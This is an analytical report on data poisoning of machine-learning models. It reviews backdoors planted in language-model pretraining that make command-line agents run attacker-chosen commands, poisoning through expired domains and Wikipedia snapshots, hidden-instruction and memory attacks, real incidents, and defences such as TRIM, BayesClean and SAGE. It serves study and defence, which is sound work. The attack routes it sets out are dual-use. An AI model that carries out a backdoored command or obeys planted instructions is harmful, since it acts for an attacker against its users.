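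Backdoors planted in pretraining can also survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor still made the agent issue a command of the attacker's choice.

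The agent had 32 attempts at each task, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt contained the command. When the trigger was an ordinary string that can turn up in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of tasks with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. Allowing 32 attempts makes these figures higher than the risk in a single attempt. If every task were equally susceptible, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. The largest model's rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

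Two further results complicate the idea of a constant number. The same volume of poisoned text, written differently, succeeded on 3.2% of tasks instead of 92.7%, so the content of the documents can matter as much as their number. With the rare string, reducing the full dose of about 500,000 documents to 2,500 lowered the success rate in one run from 20.0% to 1.4%, even though 2,500 is still ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed, so their experiments can't separate the effect of number from that of share.

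The increase in vulnerability with model size is a reason for concern about commercial models, which are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small models. Their expectation also conflicts with the hope that training on clean data will undo the poisoning, which rests partly on experiments with small models. Souly and colleagues note that an earlier study, which planted backdoors during fine-tuning, also found them more persistent in larger models.

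### From one round of training to a retrained assistant

If the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, cumulative retraining may be worse against a backdoor than retraining on a recent window, because it keeps every poisoned record and the extra clean records don't dilute the backdoor. In the earlier example of an attacker who sends 50 records a month, cumulative retraining has a lower poisoning rate after a year than a six-month window, but its training set contains 600 poisoned records instead of 300.

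None of these experiments followed an assistant through repeated rounds of user feedback. Hillel and colleagues trained on one batch. Sanderson and colleagues came closest, finding that poison in a later stage can revive a backdoor from an earlier one. Their result suggests that an operator who tests each update separately could miss an attack that builds up over several, if the attacker keeps using the same trigger.

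The largest unknown is how developers filter, sample or weight user data before training on it. They publish little about this, and Hillel and colleagues could not evaluate any proprietary safeguards. All 200 of their poisoned ratings reached the model. An assistant's millions of honest ratings may give little protection by themselves, but if a filter removed 90% of malicious ratings, an attacker would have to send 2,000 to get 200 through. If it removed 99%, the attacker would have to send 20,000.

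Attackers may also have easier options than poisoning training data. When an assistant reads web pages or documents as it works, an attacker can hide instructions in them and influence its answers immediately, without waiting for a training run. The medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this as often the more pressing risk for such tools.

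## Observations of deployed systems and reported incidents

Showing that a poisoning attack has worked outside the laboratory requires evidence that malicious data entered the training set, that the data changed the model, and how large the change was. Public accounts often document the malicious data but only assume that it damaged the model.

### Spam filters

Spam filters have the longest record, but some of the early work on "Bayesian poisoning" was about evasion. At a 2004 conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming described two attacks on POPFile, a filter that learns from the words in its owner's mail. In the first, he padded spam with random words, and only 0.04% of the messages got through. In the second, he added a hidden remote image to each message, which told the sender whether the message had arrived, and trained a second filter on that feedback. After sending 10,000 messages to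 one user, he had found a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile. The second attack was impractical, and blocking remote images stopped it. It did not depend on POPFile learning from the messages, so it was not poisoning in the sense used here.

In the same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

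A year later, Lowd and Meek found that spammers could get past a filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail, but that retraining the filter stopped this, even when the retraining data contained the attack messages. The filter probably learned to associate the added words with spam. Retraining on such messages therefore helps an attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked.

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues tested attacks meant to make the SpamBayes spam filter block legitimate mail. They used an archive of 92,189 messages, not a filter in use. One attack filled messages with a whole dictionary, and another targeted a single future message, such as a competitor's bid. For the targeted attack, they added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original inbox, but they are 6%.) When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target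 message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets. SpamBayes had more than 700,000 downloads at the time, so it was a realistic target, but the experiment does not show that anyone had attacked its users.

The best evidence from a working filter is a first-hand account from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, which learns from its users' reports. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say how many of the false labels reached the training data or whether the filter let more spam through afterwards.

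Google may well know how much its model changed. Bursztein advises operators to run each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare the results. An operator who did this before every release could measure how much the model had changed, but would have little reason to publish the measurement.

He also describes users of the forum 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down CNN's app in two app stores. This manipulated feedback, but an app's ranking can fall because its average rating fell, without a trained model being involved.

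### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. Some of the offensive posts required no learning, because users could tell Tay to repeat what they wrote. People usually say that hostile users taught Tay to post such messages, which would make the incident a rapid case of poisoning by incremental updating. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe.

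Hostile text certainly reached Tay, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the model's parameters within those few hours, or how many of Tay's posts resulted from such a change. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, nevertheless suggest in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that Tay's fame may be why businesses pay attention to poisoning. One financial company told them it worried about a similar attack on its product recommendations.

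### The VirusTotal case

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the record, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had appeared on a virus-sharing platform within a short time. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that also lists the case, adds that all the samples had the same compile time. Somebody had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants. Some variants could not run but were still classified as the same ransomware.

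Only the uploads and the labels are documented. Early versions of the entry differ on what happened next. A draft on Hack Liberty, a code-hosting site, lists the last step as poisoning the machine-learning models that identify this ransomware, and gives "None" as its source. Another version, Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, describes the samples as poisoning the dataset that the models use. The second claim is weaker and easier to support, since a contaminated dataset harms a model only if someone trains the model on it and the bad samples affect its predictions.

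The uploader's purpose is also uncertain. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against all the anti-virus products, and someone checking whether rewritten ransomware could evade detection might leave the same traces as a poisoning attempt. In an experiment, Lan and colleagues got commercial engines to mislabel harmless apps, which makes this kind of poisoning plausible but does not show that it happened in the McAfee case.

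### How much of a web dataset an outsider could control

Researchers can measure an attacker's access to training data without waiting for an attack. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of several public datasets an outsider could have replaced. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because the pictures take up too much space or belong to other people. Users download the pictures from the original sites. If a site's domain name has lapsed, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on.

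The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The number of images is calculated from the dataset's size, and the shares and downloads are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
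| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |

Carlini and colleagues counted downloads of each dataset by buying six of its lapsed domains and logging the requests, without serving any images. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had lapsed by then.

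The attacker can't edit the captions but can choose images whose captions already suit the attack. In a local copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 such images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image classifier on it. The attack made the classifier mislabel one chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. The $1,000 budget would have covered many more than 1,000 images.

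Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. A false edit that is live when its article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Wikipedia copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. They estimated from the speed of past reverts that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

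Those percentages assume that nobody stops an account that edits articles on such a scale. Carlini and colleagues expect blocks and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below them. But an attacker with a narrow aim would need far less than 6.5%, and could retry the same few articles at each snapshot.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a search for signs that someone had already poisoned a dataset by buying expired domains and replacing the images they hosted. In CC-3M, for which the researchers had the original images, only one domain had both changed hands and served different images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. The researchers found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, but they could check only a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains that served at least one altered image.

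After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that change if a file changes at all. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops the attack but also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their hashes, mostly because websites resize and recompress their pictures. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, so some users may prefer to leave it off. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots, but Carlini and colleagues do not report a fix.

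### Realistic attackers in federated learning

Poisoning can be easy to attempt and still do little damage. In federated learning, a company trains a shared model on data that stays on its users' devices. In each round, a server picks some devices, each device adjusts the model using its own data, and the server averages the adjustments. Google trains its Gboard keyboard to predict the next word this way.

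Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that the best-known attacks in this field assumed control of up to 25% of devices, or 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. They argue that an attacker could realistically feed false data to at most 0.1% of devices. Breaking into devices to send false adjustments directly is harder, so they set that limit at 0.01%. The table gives the shared model's accuracy at those limits, with no defence beyond plain averaging.

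| Task | No attack | False data, 0.1% of devices | False adjustments, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(For the handwriting task, another part of the paper gives losses of about 5 points for false data and 2 for false adjustments, which reverses their order.)

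Sampling explains some of this resistance. If the server picks 50 devices each round and 0.1% of all devices are compromised, only about 5% of rounds include a compromised one. Capping how far any single device can move the model reduced the losses to 1 point or less.

The simulations also have limits. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. An attack that ruined the model late in training would barely affect that score, but an operator would benefit from the earlier peak only if they noticed the damage and restored the better version. The simulated servers picked 25 to 50 devices a round, while production systems may pick up to 5,000, according to the paper. With 5,000, an attacker controlling 0.01% of devices would have at least one picked in about 39% of rounds. For attackers who can only supply false data, the number picked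 made no noticeable difference, because their expected share of the picked devices stays the same.

The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys of the field and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew a production system but also had an interest in its reputation. Their limits suit services with millions of small contributors, whereas the average contributor to the warfarin consortium supplied 1.7% of the records, more than either limit.

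Carlini and colleagues' attacker could afford to poison a similarly small share of a dataset, 0.01% to 0.1% in most cases, yet the attack succeeded. The two results are consistent because the attacks had different goals. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only availability attacks, while Carlini and colleagues changed how a model classified one image, a narrow target like the backdoors in language models.

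### What organisations report

Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as security, health care and government. When asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most, 10 chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack. (The answers total 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) Of the 25 that answered a question about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said that such attacks looked "futuristic" next to ordinary malware and phishing. The interviews measured worry and preparation, not the number of attacks.

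In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced an attack on an AI system. They conclude that poisoning and evasion occur in practice but are less common than other security incidents. They also found that respondents confused attacks with accidental failures. Only 29% claimed knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and the researchers recruited many of the respondents through their own contacts and online communities. The survey is therefore decent evidence that some practitioners believe they have experienced such attacks, but weaker evidence of how many have.

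In September 2025, IO (2025), a company that sells security-compliance software, announced a far higher figure, saying that 26% of surveyed organisations in the UK and the US had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning" in the past year. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers. About 780 of them therefore said that their employer had been a victim. The press then reported the managers' answers as a fact about companies, as in Infosecurity Magazine's headline *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

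That number is unlikely to be an accurate count of poisoned models. A manager can know of such an attack only if someone at the company examined the training data or found an unexplained change in a model, and most of the organisations interviewed in 2020 had no tools for that. Some respondents may have counted attempts, hostile instructions in a chatbot's input or plain bad data. IO also sells products to organisations that worry about these risks. The survey does show that many security managers now believe poisoning happens to companies like theirs.

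### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Many recent reports of "poisoned" AI concern models that read hostile text while answering a question. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), for example, uses the term "indirect data poisoning" for planting a false dataset where AI research tools will find it. In its experiments, the attack succeeded fully in about half of 450 runs, and often failed only because the tools' searches missed the false data. Such attacks can do serious harm, but they do not change the model's parameters, and removing the false dataset makes the next answer sound again. This report does not count them as poisoning because the poisoning rate and the retraining method do not affect them.

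"Memory poisoning" also differs from poisoning training data. An attacker inserts a false fact or instruction into the notes that an assistant keeps between conversations. The effect can last for weeks, but deleting the notes removes it. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia said that researchers, rather than criminals, have carried out most of these attacks so far. The distinction would be less clear if a provider later trained a model on conversations that the false notes had influenced.

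The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is a closer candidate for data poisoning. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. The attempt is well supported, but the chatbots may have found the pages through web search. To learn whether training on the pages affected a model, researchers would have to question it with web search switched off and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the pages. Using an older model for the comparison would leave doubt, because developers change much else between versions.

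Some people now poison data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to flood the web with misleading text for future models to train on, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that models learn the wrong things from them. Unusually, they are open about their intention. It is unknown whether the material survives developers' filters, and the article reports no measured change in a commercial model caused by it.

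The security company Trend Micro says it submitted a case study to ATLAS based on "a real-world data poisoning attack" on an AI model stored in the cloud. Its account concerns poorly protected stores of finished models. An intruder could alter a finished model there without touching its training data, so "data poisoning" may be the wrong term. The vendor's description alone is also not enough to confirm the attack.

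None of these reports establishes that malicious training data changed a deployed model by a measured amount. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attack could easily never become public.

### Why confirmed cases are scarce

Incident databases mostly record failures that outsiders can see. The AI Incident Database collects cases that journalists, users and researchers submit, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). A chatbot that posts insults will be in it within days, but a loan model whose errors have grown by a tenth probably won't be, because no single applicant can see the change and the lender has reason not to disclose it. One person Grosse and colleagues approached refused to join their anonymous survey, citing confidentiality.

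The operator of a poisoned model may not know that it was attacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy on clean data but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its developers have never seen the 85%, so they assume the lower figure is the best they can get from their data. When a model is retrained, developers can compare it with the previous version, but if the attack began before the first version was trained, that version would be poisoned too.

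Even an operator who finds harmful records may not be able to tell where they came from. In the worked example, two records at (1, 0) flatten the fitted line whether an attacker or a faulty web form supplied them. Ordinary errors are far more common than known attacks. Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million images in LAION-400M, about 43% of the dataset, had changed since its release, and the changes they examined all appeared innocent. A few thousand malicious images would be very hard to find among so many harmless changes.

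An operator who doesn't know who caused the damage can still measure it by refitting the model without the suspect records and comparing the two versions on trusted test cases. For a regression model, this takes seconds if the operator kept the records and noted their sources. For a large language model, retraining would usually cost too much to do on suspicion alone.

Proving intent requires evidence from outside the training values, such as which accounts sent the records, when they arrived, or traces of the software that produced them. McAfee's researchers had such evidence in the samples' identical compile times, which suggested that one person or group had made the samples in bulk, but the researchers could not tell from this what the maker wanted.

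## Tests of defences

Jagielski and colleagues published a defence called TRIM together with their attacks, and later researchers have used it as a baseline. Several of the weaknesses these later researchers found in TRIM also affect other defences that search the training data for suspicious points.

### How TRIM works

A model fitted to clean data will usually fit the clean points well and the poisoned points badly. But the operator can't fit that model without knowing which points are clean. TRIM alternates between fitting the model and identifying the clean points. It needs the $N$ training points and the number of poisoned points, $p$, which leaves $n = N - p$ clean ones.

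1. Choose $n$ of the points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate every point's residual from that model, including the points left out of the fit.
3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals and fit the model to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

In the 100-point example, a random choice of 98 points includes both poisoned points 96% of the time. The first line fitted to those 98 points is then almost flat, and the two poisoned points at (1, 0) lie about 0.392 below it. Even a clean point three standard deviations from the middle lies only about 0.13 from the line, plus or minus its own scatter. The poisoned points therefore have the largest residuals, so TRIM drops them, and the next fit returns the original line, $y = 0.2 + 0.4x$.

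TRIM always stops, because neither refitting the model nor swapping in closer points can raise the loss, and there are finitely many ways to choose $n$ points. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, it took at most a few dozen rounds, and it ran in about 0.02 seconds on the house data.

### What the guarantee covers

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage that poisoned points can do to a model defended in this way. With $a = p/n$, the ratio of poisoned to clean points, the limit is

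$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{a}{1-a}\right)L(D_{\text{tr}},\theta^\star)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model fitted to the best possible choice of $n$ points, and $\theta^\star$ is the model fitted to the clean data $D_{\text{tr}}$. For plain least squares, $L$ is the clean model's MSE. $D'$ is some subset containing at least a share $1-a$ of the clean data.

The proof starts from the fact that the best choice of $n$ points can't have a higher loss than the $n$ clean points, because those were among the options. At most $p$ of the chosen points are poisoned, so at least $n-p$ are clean. The squared errors of these clean points add up to at most $n$ times the clean loss. Their mean squared error is therefore at most $n/(n-p)$ times the clean loss, and this factor equals $1 + a/(1-a)$.

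The paper quotes a factor of 1.25 for $a$ = 20%, which is a poisoning rate of only 16.7%. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the highest in the paper's experiments, $a$ is 25% and the factor is 1.33. At a 2% rate, the factor is 1.02.

The guarantee doesn't cover the clean points outside $D'$. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on $D'$ will be close to the error on all the clean data if $a$ is small. But the defence kept the points in $D'$ because they fitted well, so they aren't a random sample and the two errors may not be close. The clean points left out might be patients with a rare gene variant. A few large misses can also raise the MSE sharply because each error is squared. If the clean MSE is 0.0001, missing one of 98 clean points by 0.5 raises the MSE to about 27 times that.

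A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies to the best choice of $n$ points, which TRIM may not find. Suppose the attacker in the worked example adds 20 points at (1, 0) instead of two, a poisoning rate of 17%. The undefended line now has a slope of −0.57 and passes within 0.095 of the poisoned points. If the clean inputs are normally distributed and the clean points lie close to their own line, about a third of those points are more than 0.095 from the poisoned line. TRIM, correctly set to drop 20 points, drops 20 clean ones from the two ends of the data and keeps every poisoned point. The next fit has a slope of about −0.68, and TRIM stops there. Keeping the 98 clean points would have given a far lower loss, but no single round moves the selection towards them.

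With 10 poisoned points in the same place, TRIM would still recover the clean line after a few rounds. A fairly small increase in the poisoning rate can therefore change its result from almost perfect to worse than with no defence.

### The 2018 tests

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM against OptP, their strongest attack, and compared it with older methods:

- Huber regression limits the pull of extreme responses.
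- RANSAC fits a model to a random sample of the data, counts how many other points lie far from it, and tries a new sample if there are too many.
- RONI (reject on negative impact), which Nelson and colleagues developed for spam filters, trains a model with and without each point and rejects the point if including it makes the model noticeably worse.

The table shows results for ridge regression on the house data. The paper gives the results for Huber regression and RONI as changes relative to the undefended model, so the table's figures for those two were calculated by multiplication.

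| Defence | Test MSE, as a multiple of the clean model's |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Huber regression | about 198 |
| RONI | about 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | no more than 1.01 |

The paper reports that TRIM's MSE was within 1% of the clean model's "in all cases" for ridge regression and LASSO, but elsewhere reports this only for most experiments. For LASSO on the house data, the defended model's MSE was 6.4% lower than the clean model's, perhaps because TRIM also removed some genuine but unusual houses.

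Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failures to poisoned points that resemble the clean data. Each method also has its own weakness. Huber regression, which withstood Flip's ordinary-looking patients in the warfarin experiment, does not limit the influence of points with extreme input values. RONI tests points one at a time, and removing one of a hundred poisoned points changes little. RANSAC needs a sample with hardly any poison. At a 20% poisoning rate, a random sample of 25 points has a 0.4% chance of being free of poison, and 25 points are far too few for a model with 275 inputs.

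TRIM had two advantages in this comparison. The researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned points, and the attacker had not designed those points to evade it.

### Guessing the poisoning rate

An operator seldom knows how much of the data is poisoned, or whether any of it is. Müller and colleagues tested how much this matters for TRIM by poisoning the warfarin, loan and house data with 4% Flip points and running the defence with assumed poisoning rates from 0% to 10%. The test error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct, and higher when it was too low or too high. TRIM leaves poison in the data if the assumed rate is too low, and removes genuine records that the model should learn from if it is too high.

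Müller and colleagues developed iTrim, which runs TRIM at a series of assumed poisoning rates and records the training loss each time. The loss falls steeply as TRIM removes more of the poisoned points, then hardly changes once they are gone. iTrim stops at the first assumed rate where the loss differs from the previous one by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.001.

The table applies this to the worked example, assuming that the clean points have an MSE of 0.0001 around their own line.

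| Points TRIM drops | Training loss | Change from the row above | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0048 | – | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0029 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | less than 0.0001 | 0.40 |

The loss levels off after two points are discarded, which is the correct number. The rule as printed discards three, because it stops only after a step in which the loss no longer falls. The third point is clean, but losing it does no harm here. Müller and colleagues found that any threshold between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well on their datasets, but in this example a threshold of 0.05 would end the removal after one point and leave the slope at 0.16.

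They compared the two defences on 26 datasets poisoned with Flip, at rates from 0% to 10%. TRIM always assumed a rate of 14%, to imitate a cautious operator, while iTrim searched for the rate, up to 14%. Both reduced the damage, and iTrim did better throughout, especially when there was little poison. When TRIM assumes 14%, it discards about 12% of all records, so with 2% poison it would discard roughly a tenth of the genuine ones.

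On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim brought the median model's error back to the clean level and cut the median loss of acceptable doses from 21% to zero. The worst result was for support vector regression, whose error stayed 3% above the clean model's. iTrim took 1.6 minutes on average, which is negligible for a model retrained weekly or monthly.

These results cover only one attack, Flip, which creates a sharp bend in the loss by giving its poisoned points the most extreme responses available. If the poisoned points lay closer to the clean data, the loss would fall gradually and iTrim might not detect any points to remove.

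### Poison that stays close to the clean data

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested defences against their attack at several trade-offs between damage and concealment. The attacker did not know which defence the operator would use. The researchers measured each defence's gain, the percentage by which it lowered the test error compared with no defence. A negative gain means that the defence raised the error.

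Besides TRIM and Huber regression, they tested three defences that work differently:

- SEVER looks at the gradient of each point's loss, which shows how that point would move the model. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the points that are extreme in that direction.
- Proda, which Wen and colleagues proposed together with their Nopt attack, fits models to many small random groups of points. For each model, it finds the training points with the smallest errors and refits to them. It then keeps the refitted model with the lowest error.
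- DUTI uses a small trusted set to identify the training points that do most to raise the error on it.

Proda could avoid TRIM's failure in the example with 20 poisoned points, because it needs only one clean group to start from. With groups of five and a poisoning rate of 20%, about a third of the groups are clean, and with 29 groups the chance that none is clean is less than 1 in 100,000. At a 45% rate, Proda needs 223 groups. But five points can't determine a model with 88 inputs, so on data like the loan records even a clean group gives a poor starting model.

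The table gives the findings that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe for particular datasets, at poisoning rates of up to 45%.

| Data | Clean training points | Inputs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | Huber regression did poorly; defences overall did worse for neural networks than for linear models |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | Huber regression did poorly |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | Huber regression and DUTI did poorly |
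| Household energy use | 9,868 | 16 | The only dataset on which Huber regression did not do poorly |

(DUTI's failure on the Boston data may be due to its trusted set, which contained only eight houses.)

For linear models, TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly performed well at low poisoning rates and badly at high ones. Even against the attack that aimed only to do damage, some defences helped at rates below about 15% but made the model worse at higher rates. When the attacker concentrated on concealment, most defences had a negative gain.

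Part of this may be due to how the researchers set up the defences. Defences that must reject a fixed number of points always rejected 40% of them. If 10% of the points were poisoned, a defence that caught them all would still have discarded a third of the clean data. This setting is fair for an operator who doesn't know the poisoning rate and fears the worst, but it is harsh on TRIM. In a separate test on artificial data, the researchers told TRIM the correct number, and it still began to miss poisoned points when the poisoning rate reached about 24%. Their explanation is that the poisoned points have by then pulled the model so far that the clean points have the larger errors, as in the example with 20 points.

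Hidden attacks do less damage to begin with, so a negative gain can mean that a defence adds a modest loss to one that was already modest. The results for TRIM are fairly reassuring when a few per cent of the training data is poisoned, which is more than many outsiders could supply. They are much less reassuring when an attacker controls a fifth of the data, for example by taking over many sensors of the same make.

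### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed their own defence, BayesClean, which needs neither the poisoning rate nor a trusted set. It uses Bayesian linear regression to give each prediction a standard deviation, $\sigma$, which combines the scatter of the data with the uncertainty about the weights. BayesClean accepts points close to the prediction, flags those further away for inspection and rejects the most distant.

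Poisoned points that disagree with the clean data increase the scatter, so $\sigma$ grows with the size of the attack and the accepted band widens. On artificial data, BayesClean still filtered out the poison at a 30% poisoning rate, where TRIM had failed. On the real data, it did better than most of the other defences once the rate exceeded 20% to 30%, including against hidden attacks.

At lower rates it was only about as good as the others. It was weaker on neural networks, for which several gains were negative, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. It may also waste a lot of data. In the experiments, BayesClean rejected the flagged points as well, which left only those within half a $\sigma$ of the prediction. If clean errors follow a normal distribution, about 62% of clean points lie outside that band when there is no attack. (The printed formulas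 compare absolute values instead of distances from the prediction, which would give a different band. The calculation follows the description in the text.)

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that attacks up to a stated size cannot change a prediction, or can change it only within known limits. One common design splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote or, in regression, by taking the median. The contents of each point alone determine its part, for example through a hash, so adding one poisoned point can affect only one model.

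Suppose an operator splits the data into five parts, trains a model on each, and uses the median of their predictions. Trained on clean data, the models would predict 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50 for some case, so the median is 0.48. An attacker who adds two points can corrupt at most two of the models. If both then predict 0, the median drops to 0.46 at worst, and if both predict 1, it rises to 0.50 at most. No two added points can move the median outside that range, even if they come from a new kind of attack. The guarantee no longer holds with three poisoned points.

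A model trained on one poisoned part of the data can be worse than a single model trained on the whole poisoned set. In the worked example, a model trained on 19 clean points and one point at (1, 0) predicts 0.333 at $x$ = 0.7, while a single model trained on all 100 points predicts 0.392. The defence works as long as such models are in the minority, because the median then stays within the range of the other models' predictions.

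The price is accuracy, because each model learns from much less data. To withstand $p$ poisoned points, the median needs more than $2p$ parts, so the average part must hold fewer than $N/2p$ points. That limit depends only on the poisoning rate:

| Poisoning rate to withstand | Average points per part, fewer than |
|---|---|
| 2% | 25 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 |

At a 2% poisoning rate, each warfarin model would have to learn 167 weights from fewer than 25 patients, which is not possible, and adding patients would not help unless the attacker's share fell. The design is better suited to very large datasets in which an attacker controls a tiny share. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) applied it to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With 50 parts, the design certified half of the test images against nine added images (0.018% of the training set),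 but overall accuracy was only about 70%.

The guarantee also holds only up to a set number of poisoned points. If the certificate covers nine and the attacker adds ten, the guarantee no longer applies, although the model may still be right.

### Cleaning from a few verified examples

An expert who inspects training data may find poisoned examples as well as confirm clean ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used both kinds. They assumed that someone had verified just 22 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. An ordinary classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them. SAGE instead uses a network that the researchers had trained on a different set of photographs to place similar images close together. It then compares every other training image with the 22 and estimates the probability of poison as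 a weighted share:

$$\hat g=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity to verified image $j$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE removes an image if $\hat g$ is at least 0.5.

Because there are ten times as many clean examples as poisoned ones, an image must resemble the poisoned ones clearly more. If $\tau$ is 13 and the image is equally similar to all the clean examples, its similarity to the poisoned ones has to be at least 0.18 higher. (The paper gives $\tau$ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another. At 3.5 the gap would have to be 0.66.)

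In each test, 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%) were poisoned, and all the poisoned images had correct labels. Against three attacks that each aimed to change the classification of one picture, the defence SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 poisoned images. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, and 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Against one of the attacks, a competing defence called EPIC also cut the success rate to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE.

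Backdoors were harder to remove. Without a defence, the four Han and colleagues tested worked on 90% to 94% of images with the trigger, and after cleaning they still worked on 13% to 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but the success rate of the one attack tested fell from 30% to 10%.

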